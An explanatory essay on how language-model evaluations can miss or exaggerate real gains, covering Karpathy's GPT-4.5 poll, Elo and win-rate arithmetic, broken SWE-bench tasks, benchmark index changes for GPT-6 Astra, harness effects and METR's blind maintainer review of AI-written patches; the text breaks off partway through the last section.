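# Judging the quality of AI output: why real gains can go unseen, and how to run evaluations that detect them

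## What a flat result can mean

Evaluating a language model means measuring how well it does some kind of work, and usually whether it does that work better than an earlier or rival model. Developers use the results to decide what to release, customers to decide what to pay for, and researchers to judge how fast the technology is moving. Much of the measuring relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Where possible, an automated grader, such as a set of software tests, applies the rules. Work such as poems and legal memos is hard to score automatically, so people often read it and give a verdict. These people may be expert judges, who have professional training in the kind of work under review, or lay readers, who don't.

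Either method can miss a capability gain (a real improvement in what a model can do) or register a gain when the work has hardly improved. A small public experiment from February 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell which has happened.

### Karpathy's poll and OpenAI's testers

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, on 27 February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had been trying it for a few days, estimated that its initial training took about ten times as much computation as that of GPT-4, released in 2023. Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an "odd" model, question its price* reproduces his launch post at length. In it, he wrote that "everything is a little bit better", though not in ways that are easy to point to. He expected no advance in maths or code, because OpenAI had not trained the model to reason at length before answering, but he looked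 for one in humour, analogy, creativity and knowledge of the world.

So he ran a test. He chose five amusing prompts, took one answer to each from GPT-4 and one from GPT-4.5, and posted every pair on X as an image, followed by a poll asking which answer was better. He planned to hold back the models' identities for eight hours. Investing.com's *GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the votes:

| Prompt | Share preferring GPT-4.5 |
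|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 "roasts" GPT-4, which answers back | 56% |
| A stand-up routine about OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and ancient mythology | 35% |
| A nostalgic poem by a retired search engine | 35% |
| The to-do list of a black hole with imposter syndrome | 36% |

GPT-4.5 won one of five rounds, with an average of 41% of the vote. This surprised Karpathy, who thought it had done much better in subtle matters of tone, cadence and creativity. According to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 Reviewed* (2025), he found it better in all five cases and attributed the disagreement to "high taste", and one person replied that the voters had poor taste.

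Accounts of the poll differ on which model GPT-4.5 was compared with. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), names GPT-4o, a later and much cheaper model than GPT-4. Karpathy named GPT-4 in both the launch post and his post on the results. A review titled *GPT4.5* quotes the opening line of the results post.

The opponent matters because OpenAI had run its own comparison, against GPT-4o, and got the opposite result. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) reports the percentage of queries on which human testers preferred the new model, but not the number of testers or queries. DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5* lists the percentages as 56.8% for creative queries, 63.2% for professional ones and 57.0% for everyday ones. Karpathy's prompts were all creative, the category where OpenAI's margin was smallest, and he used a different opponent and different readers. The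 two results therefore do not strictly contradict each other, although they give very different impressions of the model.

### Win rates and Elo points

OpenAI's percentages are win rates. A win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons, in which a judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better, that one side wins. Evaluators often convert win rates into Elo points, a rating scale that comes from chess. Only the gap between two ratings has meaning. If one model leads another by *d* points, then

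expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 90 points gives a win rate of 63%, because d/400 is 0.225, 10^(−0.225) is about 0.60, and 1/1.60 is about 0.63. A lead of 45 points gives 56%, 121 points gives 67%, and 400 points gives 91%, while no lead gives 50%. The inverse formula, d = 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)), converts OpenAI's professional win rate of 63.2% to a lead of 94 points, and the creative and everyday win rates to leads of 48 and 49 points.

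These are respectable leads. *On GPT-4.5*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the AI commentator Nathan Labenz warning readers not to underrate a 63% win rate on professional queries. Labenz recalled that the original GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 only 70 to 30. That is a lead of 147 Elo points, for a step that most people in the field remember as large.

A model with a 90-point lead still loses 37% of single comparisons. Someone who tries ten prompts on both models should expect to prefer the older one on three or four of them, and those will be easy to remember and to post. Small leads also add up over successive releases, which is hard to notice from any one release. If two successive models each gain 45 points, each beats its predecessor only 56% of the time, but the newest beats the oldest 63% of the time.

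The best-known ratings of this kind come from Chatbot Arena (later called LMArena), a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. The site at first updated its ratings after each vote, much as chess ratings are updated after each game. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the switch to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that fits all the votes together, which made the ratings more stable and the margins of error more precise. Points still convert to win rates in the same way.

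### Five explanations

If a comparison shows a new model doing about the same as the old one, or slightly worse, there are five ordinary explanations, and different evidence would support each.

- There is no gain. Judges who reliably pick the better answer when the evaluator has planted a known difference still split evenly on the real pairs, and further judgements only narrow the result around 50%.
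- The tasks leave no room for a gain, as when both models already score near the maximum (a ceiling effect). Judges call many pairs equal, and a gap opens once the evaluator switches to harder tasks.
- The test measures something else. Its scores do not follow an independent measure of the quality in question, such as whether a professional would accept the work.
- The judges cannot see the gain. Other judges, with more training or more time and just as ignorant of which model wrote what, look at the same pairs and agree with one another on the winner.
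- There are too few judgements. The margin of error is wide enough to include a gain worth having, and the gap emerges as the evaluator adds tasks.

A flat result can have more than one cause at once. The test may not measure the quality it is supposed to measure, which is a problem of validity, or it may have too few judgements, which is a problem of reliability. A reliable test gives about the same answer when repeated. A program that grades essays by counting their words is perfectly reliable but almost useless for judging quality. Collecting more judgements makes a result more reliable but no more valid, so an evaluator who responds to every flat result by recruiting more voters will sometimes end up with a very precise measurement of the wrong thing.

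Karpathy's poll can be checked against each of these five possible meanings. It is hard to believe that GPT-4.5 had gained nothing anywhere. On OpenAI's figures, it answered 62.5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, and 71.4% against 53.6% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The software company Box reported, in the article that Kowatek reposts, that GPT-4.5 correctly extracted 19 percentage points more fields than GPT-4o from a collection of over 510 commercial contracts. But none of these tests covers jokes or poems, and a model can get better at reading contracts without getting better at writing jokes. Karpathy himself has given a reason to expect such uneven progress. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his argument that developers can train models efficiently where a machine can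 check the result, and that progress is slower in writing or consulting, where they have no clean metric to train against. GPT-4.5 may really have been no better than GPT-4 at the five tasks in the poll.

The tasks may also have been poorly suited to showing a difference. Mowshowitz voted on the five pairs himself and sided with the majority on all but one. On the three where this meant choosing GPT-4, he thought both answers were bad and GPT-4's "modestly less awful". If both models are bad at stand-up comedy, a vote between them shows only which answer people dislike less. This floor effect can hide a real gain, much as a ceiling effect can. Mowshowitz also wanted OpenAI to have given its testers an "about the same" button, or to have left out the questions that GPT-4o already answered about as well as anyone could. Without either, testers have to guess on tied pairs, which pulls every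 win rate toward 50%.

The poll was also a poor test of the improvements OpenAI claimed. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* notes that OpenAI highlighted two capabilities in the release, fewer hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and better emotional intelligence. A black hole's to-do list gives readers no chance to notice that the model gets fewer facts wrong, and a single comic text reveals little about how it handles a user in distress. A fair test of those claims would need factual questions and conversations. The poll tested at best short comic writing, and perhaps only which joke works on someone glancing at an image in a feed.

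However many people voted, the poll covered only five prompts, with one answer per model, and a model gives a different answer each time it runs. If OpenAI's creative win rate of 56.8% is right and each prompt is treated as one independent draw, which is a simplification, the newer model has an 11% chance of losing at least four of the five rounds. The poll result is therefore somewhat surprising under OpenAI's figure, but not nearly surprising enough to refute it. More votes on the same five pairs would measure X users' opinions of those pairs more precisely, but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how the models compare on other creative writing.

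### Whether the voters lacked taste

The remaining explanation is the one Karpathy suggested, that the judges could not see the gain. This is plausible. Reece Rogers of *Wired*, quoted by Investing.com, thought that only seasoned chatbot users might notice the improvement, and expert and lay readers do often differ over writing. But the poll alone cannot show that this happened.

The evidence that the voters chose wrongly is Karpathy's own judgment that GPT-4.5's answers were better, and he did not judge them blind. He had put the pairs together, so he knew which model wrote each answer, and he expected the new model to be a little better at everything. His disagreement with the voters could come from their bad taste or from his bias toward the new model.

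Other attentive readers did not all agree with him either. The writer Nabeel Qureshi found the difference between the two poems obvious. Mowshowitz, who uses these models constantly, mostly voted with the crowd and wondered whether he lacked taste too. He also tried Claude, Anthropic's model, as a model judge, meaning a language model that scores or compares output in place of a person. He asked it to guess the authors, predict the public's choice and name the better text, and its answers to all three looked random to him. He warned that under this whole line of argument, taste can come to mean whatever people with taste prefer.

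Lay readers can also prefer GPT-4.5. Within days it reached first place on Chatbot Arena, with a little over 3,200 votes according to *GPT 4.5 Becomes #1 on Chatbot Arena!* (Sharma, 2025). Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* lists creative writing among the categories it led. Like Karpathy's voters, Arena voters are mostly anonymous members of the public, although they write their own prompts and may be keener users. If poor taste were enough to hide the gain, it should have hidden it on Chatbot Arena too.

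To test the taste explanation better at little expense, someone could give several professional writers a few dozen pairs, hide the models' names, and have each writer choose alone. If the writers mostly agreed on GPT-4.5 while lay readers split, that would be good evidence that the lay readers missed something. If the writers split too, it would be more likely that the answers were about equally good, or that people like different jokes. Karpathy soon gave up the taste explanation. In a later post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he described an "evaluation crisis" and said he feared that his informal "vibe checks" were misleading, with too much room for confirmation bias and too few samples. He concluded that he did not really know how good the models were.

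### Scores that rise without the work improving

The opposite error is to assume that a rising score means a better model, and Chatbot Arena provides an example from the same week. Neowin also lists maths among the categories that GPT-4.5 led. OpenAI's own announcement reported that GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, while o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason at length, scored 87.3%. Voters in the maths category were therefore not mainly rewarding the ability to solve hard problems. They may have asked easy questions that every leading model gets right and chosen on clarity or manner.

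Developers also have a reason to optimize for rankings like this. Karpathy said in the same post that AI companies had begun to overfit to the Arena, meaning that they tuned their models to its particular prompts and voters. He said they collect the Arena prompts that pass through their systems, run large numbers of private tests against the Arena and, worst in his view, train directly on the rankings. Each practice can raise a model's rating without making it more useful to anyone outside the website.

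People can make this mistake without a leaderboard. The essayist Thane Ruthenis, whom Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, suspects that a more appealing personality is enough to make a model feel cleverer. This happened to him with OpenAI's research tool Deep Research, whose summaries he first found dense and intelligent but later decided were mostly the usual machine-made filler. A pleasant manner is a surface feature, a trait such as length, layout or confident tone that can sway a judge without being the quality in question. Surface features can make a model seem better when it hasn't improved, as easily as they can hide a real gain.

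Sometimes evaluators cannot tell a real gain from a false one by ratings alone. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed GPT-4.5 at 1441 points and a late March 2025 version of GPT-4o at 1440, which implies a nearly even split of votes between them. OpenAI's testers had given GPT-4.5 a lead of 48 to 94 points over the February version of GPT-4o. OpenAI may have made GPT-4o, the cheaper model, much better within a month, or just better at pleasing Arena voters. The two groups of judges may also have had different preferences all along. To decide between these explanations, evaluators need new tasks that the developers haven't tuned either model for, and blind judges whose verdicts they have independent reason to trust.

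## Choosing tasks that leave room for a gain to show

Even with careful scoring, the choice of tasks can hide a real gain. How much of the gain appears in the scores depends on how hard the tasks are for the models being compared.

### Ceilings, floors and the middle

Exam designers have a simple way to describe this. They give each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, put both on one scale, and assume that the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

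P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.72. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) credits the model to Rasch (1960) and treats language models as the test-takers and benchmark questions as the exam. The formula is the Elo formula in different units, with the task as the opponent, and one unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points.

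Suppose a new model is exactly one unit more capable than the old one, and all the tasks in a benchmark are equally hard. The table shows the gap between the models, in standard errors, at three levels of difficulty. A standard error is the typical amount by which chance would move the gap if the evaluator drew a fresh set of similar tasks, and a gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be luck.

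| Old model's score | New model's score | Gap with 100 tasks | Gap with 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1.2 standard errors | 2.8 |
| 50% | 73% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| 95% | 98% | 1.2 | 2.7 |

In the last row, the gap is 3.1 percentage points and the standard error with 100 tasks is √(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.98 × 0.02/100), or about 2.6 points. Most people would dismiss that result. On 100 tasks of medium difficulty, the same improvement produces a 23-point gap, which is hard to miss. Using 500 easy tasks makes the improvement detectable, but costs five times as much and still gives weaker evidence than 100 tasks of medium difficulty.

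Real tasks also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, a property testers call discrimination, so a task of the right difficulty can still be poor at showing a gain. In the formula, discrimination multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. With a multiplier of 2, a one-unit gain in ability raises a model's success rate from 50% to 88%, but with 0.5 it only reaches 62%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of eight fitted benchmarks.

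### Broken tasks lower the ceiling

The highest score a model can reach on a benchmark may be well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, a model has to fix a reported problem, and hidden software tests check the fix. By early 2026 the best score had taken six months to rise from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

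They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that names the function something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that nobody asked for, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

That makes 82 faulty tasks out of 500. If no model could pass any of them, the true maximum would be 83.6%, and the top score of 80.9% would be 97% of that. Counting all 500 tasks, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over the seemingly slow six months is a gain of 0.35 units on the logistic scale. On the 418 sound tasks alone, it would be a rise from about 90% to 97%, or 1.2 units, more than three times as much.

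The real distortion is probably smaller, because models did pass some of the broken tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning drew on its memory of the project's later release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Part of the rise may therefore come from memory, which would make the gain look larger than it is, while the faulty tests make it look smaller. Nobody can separate the two effects using the score alone.

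OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks, and later audited that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and confirmed that 200 were broken. A separate review, with five engineers per task, counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

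One might expect a benchmark with 30% broken tasks to top out near 70%, but the best models had reached 80.3%. They failed only about 144 tasks, so even if every one of those was broken, they must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks, or 105 if the engineers' count is right. Some faults make a task too easy. The engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the whole benchmark was that the tests checked too little, so that an incomplete fix could pass. (Whether a fix that passes sound tests would satisfy a project's maintainers is a further question.)

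Faulty answer keys can also make models look more reliable than they are, if evaluators blame a model's few remaining errors on the key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up examples from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that leading models still failed some elementary-school maths problems.

### GPT-6 Astra on easy and hard tests

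OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 to replace GPT-5.6 Sol as its top model. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the two on several dozen tests. The last column below gives each change in score in logistic units, assuming that the tasks within each test are equally difficult and that the true maximum is 100%.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Percentage points | Logistic units |
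|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 97.5% | 98.5% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a computer's command line) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows across several apps) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 | 1.8 |

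Astra gained 1.4 points over Sol on both GPQA Diamond and DeepSWE. GPQA left hardly any room for improvement, but Sol failed more than a quarter of the DeepSWE tasks, so the small gain there suggests that Astra isn't much better at that kind of work, unless many of the remaining tasks are broken. Both gains may also be noise. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on how someone runs them.

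On launch day, the overall score on the Intelligence Index showed almost no gain for Astra over Sol. The index, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), is a weighted average of about ten benchmarks. Version 4.1.1, in force since 6 August, gave Astra 61.2 and Sol 60.9. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis replaced that version, dropping GPQA Diamond, which it called saturated, and adding AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents. Astra then led by 4 points. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis had also moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced a test simulating a bank's customer-support desk with AutomationBench. Astra scored 53 and Sol 47. The gap had grown from 0.3 points to 6 within days, although neither model had changed.

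Those six points come mostly from two places. Multiplying each change that Artificial Analysis reported by the test's weight in the index gives:

| Component | Weight | Sol to Astra | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge test), hallucination rate | 5% | 92% to 51% | +2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 39.9% to 59.1% | +1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | up about 90 Elo | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench | 5% | 60% to 69% | +0.4 |
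| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | up 4 points | +0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 27% to 31% | +0.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 10% | down about 45 Elo | −0.2 |

The last row assumes that the index converts Elo points at the same rate for GDPval-AA as for AA-Briefcase. The four tests not shown make up the small remainder.

Hallucinations had already fallen on launch day. Version 4.1.1 already included AA-Omniscience, with slightly lower weights, and this should have put Astra about two points ahead. Since the two models tied, Astra must have lost nearly as much elsewhere. TNW lists losses on GDPval-AA, banking support, scientific programming and long-context reasoning. So the launch-day tie was partly a ceiling effect and partly the result of real gains and losses averaging out.

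By October, all four of those tests were gone from the index. Artificial Analysis removed the banking test in September and the other three with version 5.0, according to the version history on its methodology page. The company had been planning version 5 for months and explained the September changes as a move to harder tasks that developers can't train on, so there is no need to suspect favouritism. Still, someone who compares Astra and Sol on the present index will see Astra's strengths but not what got worse.

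### Better analysis, worse presentation

Of this evidence, the long office projects are closest to professional work. AA-Briefcase gives a model a simulated business project that runs over several weeks, with thousands of files such as spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts, and the model has to produce the documents a client would expect. Model judges check each submission against pass-or-fail criteria. They also compare pairs of submissions twice, once for the depth of the analysis and once for how professionally the work is presented. Artificial Analysis turns all three results into Elo points and combines them.

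Astra's combined lead of about 90 points corresponds to a 63% win rate. Its analysis and its pass rate on the criteria clearly improved, but its presentation got worse, and Sol still led every model in that area. OpenAI's launch post had praised Astra for polished documents and well-laid-out slides. A reader who skimmed both models' reports could reasonably have preferred Sol's.

Astra scored 45 points lower than Sol, however, on GDPval-AA v2, which Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's GDPval, a set of economically valuable tasks across 44 occupations. That difference means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took far fewer turns (rounds in which the model does something, such as running code, and sees the result). It averaged 24 per task at its highest effort setting, against 45 for Sol and 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

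Perhaps Astra stops before it has checked and improved its work. In that case its habits would have worsened more than its ability, and users might get the quality back by telling it to keep going. Or the judges, who see finished documents, may have marked Astra down for the same weak presentation that showed up in AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis reported the turn counts but didn't test either explanation. An evaluator could test the first fairly easily by running the same tasks again with an instruction to review the work before handing it in.

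### The same tasks in two set-ups

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it the task and tools and stores its earlier steps. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this near-floor score partly to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

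When Astra came out, ARC Prize, the benchmark's owner, tested it in two harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one with OpenAI's memory features. OpenAI's launch table set the 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like gain, as TNW later pointed out after repeating OpenAI's comparison, is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous.

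ARC Prize also ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the memory features, it scored 96.7% with no reasoning and at most 99.9% at the other levels. The set-up with memory features may be the better guide to how Astra performs in OpenAI's own products, but it can no longer distinguish a model that reasons at length from one that doesn't. ARC Prize now publishes both numbers. An evaluator comparing models should use the same set-up for every model.

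### Whether the tasks stand for the work

Tasks of the right difficulty are no use if they test the wrong thing. Researchers call how well a test measures what it is meant to measure its construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest check on how benchmark makers handle it, in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of the rest, and 29 expert reviewers settled on 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. The reviewers then answered the same questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions drawn from it.

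Nearly every paper had a weakness. Of the 78% that defined what they were measuring, almost half used a contested definition, as papers on "harmlessness" tend to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Readily available datasets supplied all the tasks in 12% of the benchmarks and some of them in another 27%. 53% offered evidence that the test measured what it claimed to, 32% included a human baseline, and 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

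Convenient tasks can mislead in ways that are easy to overlook. One of Bean and colleagues' examples is AIME, a school mathematics competition. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it would handle the awkward numbers in ordinary problems.

A single reviewer coded most of the papers in the review, and when two people coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which now include many of the most closely watched ones. Its percentages describe academic practice up to 2024. The Astra results suggest that newer tests have more realistic tasks, though some of the old questions about what a score means remain.

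### Whether capability has a scale

An overall index depends on its weights, which somebody has to choose. Some researchers would rather let the data do more of the work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI progress, fits the logistic model to results from several mathematics benchmarks at once, so that each question gets its own difficulty and discrimination and every model gets one ability score. For another test, on which models can get points by guessing and cannot reach 100%, Epoch AI first rescales the raw score:

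corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate)

If guessing earns 25% and the best possible score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50% when rescaled to the range between them. Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up on three of its four measures, and that models trained to reason at length were improving two to three times as fast as other models.

Saying that progress "sped up" claims more than saying that model B beats model A. It requires a scale on which equal steps stand for equal amounts of improvement, as degrees do on a thermometer, and sceptics argue that capability has no such scale. The equal steps in the logistic model come from the choice of formula. If A is e^ability and D is e^difficulty, the formula becomes P = A / (A + D), and every prediction stays the same. When a model family gains one unit of ability each year, its A is multiplied by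 about 2.72 each year. The same progress is therefore steady on the ability scale and exponential on the A scale, and no test result could show which description is right.

This is a serious objection to headlines about the speed of progress, and to reading Astra's 53 against Sol's 47 as "13% better". It matters much less for the questions evaluators usually ask, because stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the models or any task-level prediction. An evaluator can find out how often Astra will finish a command-line job, or how often a judge will prefer its report, without settling what a unit of capability is.

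Rankings are a little less secure than that suggests, because changing the weights can reverse them even though stretching the scale can't. The basic logistic model assumes that a more capable AI model has a better chance on every task. But *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions* notes that models differ systematically in which questions suit them. Astra and Sol are an example. An index built mostly from GDPval-AA and presentation scores would put Sol first.

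### Picking the tasks

A pilot can identify suitable tasks. The evaluator runs two or three existing models on every candidate task, several times each, and looks for tasks that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Ideally, the pilot leaves out the models under comparison. If the evaluator keeps only the tasks that the old model failed, these will include some that it failed by bad luck, and the new model will look better than it is. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes one way around this, which is to call a question saturated when the three strongest models from the previous half-year all get it right, and then test newer models on the rest.

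The next step is to drop the tasks that all the pilot models pass or all of them fail, and to record how many were dropped. If 300 out of 500 were too easy, a big gain on the other 200 is real, but a customer whose work resembles the 300 may never notice it. Some of the easy tasks are worth keeping as a separate reliability check, since strong models still make mistakes on simple problems. For outputs with no pass mark, such as reports or stories, the tasks to drop are those where judges rate most pairs of outputs as equal.

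The next step is to read the failed attempts at each task that most models fail, checking whether a competent person could succeed from the instructions alone and whether the scoring would accept a good answer that differs from the expected one. It also helps to read a sample of the successes, because reading only failures can't reveal scoring that lets bad work through. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports that many questions with low discrimination, meaning that strong models miss them about as often as weak ones, turned out to be mislabelled, so such questions are worth checking early.

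Keeping some fresh tasks private makes it harder for developers to tune their models to a test. Artificial Analysis now gives nearly half of its index's weight to tests with private questions or answers for this reason. OpenAI addressed the same worry in its security tests by using recent material. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. On a new version with flaws from only the previous three months, the launch table gave Astra 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. TNW reports that OpenAI later changed Sol's figure to 11.5% and then considered changing it back. The gap is wider than on the original version with either figure. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the lower scores don't prove that the models had seen the old ones. But the new set can show further gains by Astra, which had already reached the maximum score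 on the old one.

Finally, an evaluation should report each quality separately. For Astra, that would mean separate lines for analysis, presentation, hallucinations and GDPval-AA, each with its margin of error, harness and effort setting. Based on those figures, a consultancy that redesigns every document anyway could reasonably switch to Astra, while a team that sends slides straight to clients might stay with Sol.

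## Checking an automatic score against expert acceptance: the case of code

An automated grader costs little to run and gives the same output the same score every time, but it checks only what somebody wrote a check for. To find out how much it misses, an evaluator can show the same outputs to people who judge such work as part of their ordinary work. Code suits this well because open-source projects have maintainers, the programmers who look after a project and decide which changes go into software that other people run.

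### How SWE-bench Verified scores a fix

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark whose faulty tests OpenAI audited, draws its tasks from twelve software projects. Each task is based on a real bug report and the pull request (a proposed change submitted for review) that fixed the bug. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of edits to the code).

The grader then applies the patch and runs unit tests, small programs that each run a piece of the code and check the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests. Some failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch fixes the bug. Others passed before and after, so they check whether the patch breaks something that used to work. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups.

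"Verified" refers to human screening. OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier, larger benchmark, with three developers rating each task. It removed every task in which any of the three found a serious fault, 68.3% of the total. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the screened one, perhaps partly because the remaining tasks are easier.

The tasks are small. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the screeners thought that an engineer who knew the project would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. The human fixes changed an average of 5 lines in the quicker group and 14 in the slower one. Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

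A patch can pass the grader's tests and still be poor. The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss damage elsewhere in the project. The tests may also cover only part of the bug. They don't check whether the code is readable, repeats a function the project already has, or ignores the project's conventions.

### METR's blind review

*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a pilot in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 programming tasks. But when METR's own staff read 15 of its patches, they judged none ready to merge. The tasks were large, with human fixes averaging over 500 changed lines.

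METR's main study followed in March 2026. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* names the researchers as Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's benchmark runs of five models released between June 2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

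The researchers deleted leftover debugging files from the patches that had passed the tests, then uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the bug. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted them or requested changes. Those who requested changes gave the main reason. They also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%, and estimated how long they would have needed to write a proper fix themselves.

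The researchers mixed in 47 patches written by human developers, which were the original fixes for a random half of the tasks. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They reviewed in waves and never saw the same bug twice in one wave. METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient with a bug they had seen before. In all, the maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests.

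The set-up differed from a real review in several ways. The maintainers had to work without continuous integration, the software that projects normally use to run tests and style checks on every proposed change, because it couldn't run on the old versions of the code. They did know that the patches had passed an automated grader. The researchers also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models, since a good patch normally includes tests. Most importantly, each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems.

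### Adjusting for reviewers who reject good work

The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (68%), although their projects had already merged all of them. The 68% is the human reference baseline, the score that accepted human work gets under the same judging procedure. Without it, most readers would compare the models with 100%. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the baseline, so if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

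A slightly fuller formula shows what this division assumes. Suppose that maintainers accept a share *a* of the patches that deserve merging and a share *b* of those that don't. If they accept a share *r* of a model's patches, the share that deserves merging is

(r − b) / (a − b).

This is the correction for guessing that Epoch AI used, with new letters. METR's version sets *a* to 68% for every model and *b* to zero. Other values give quite different scores for a model with an acceptance rate of 34%:

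| Assumption | Adjusted score |
|---|---|
| Maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones (METR's version) | 50% |
| They accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones | 41% |
| They accept 55% of good patches and no bad ones | 62% |
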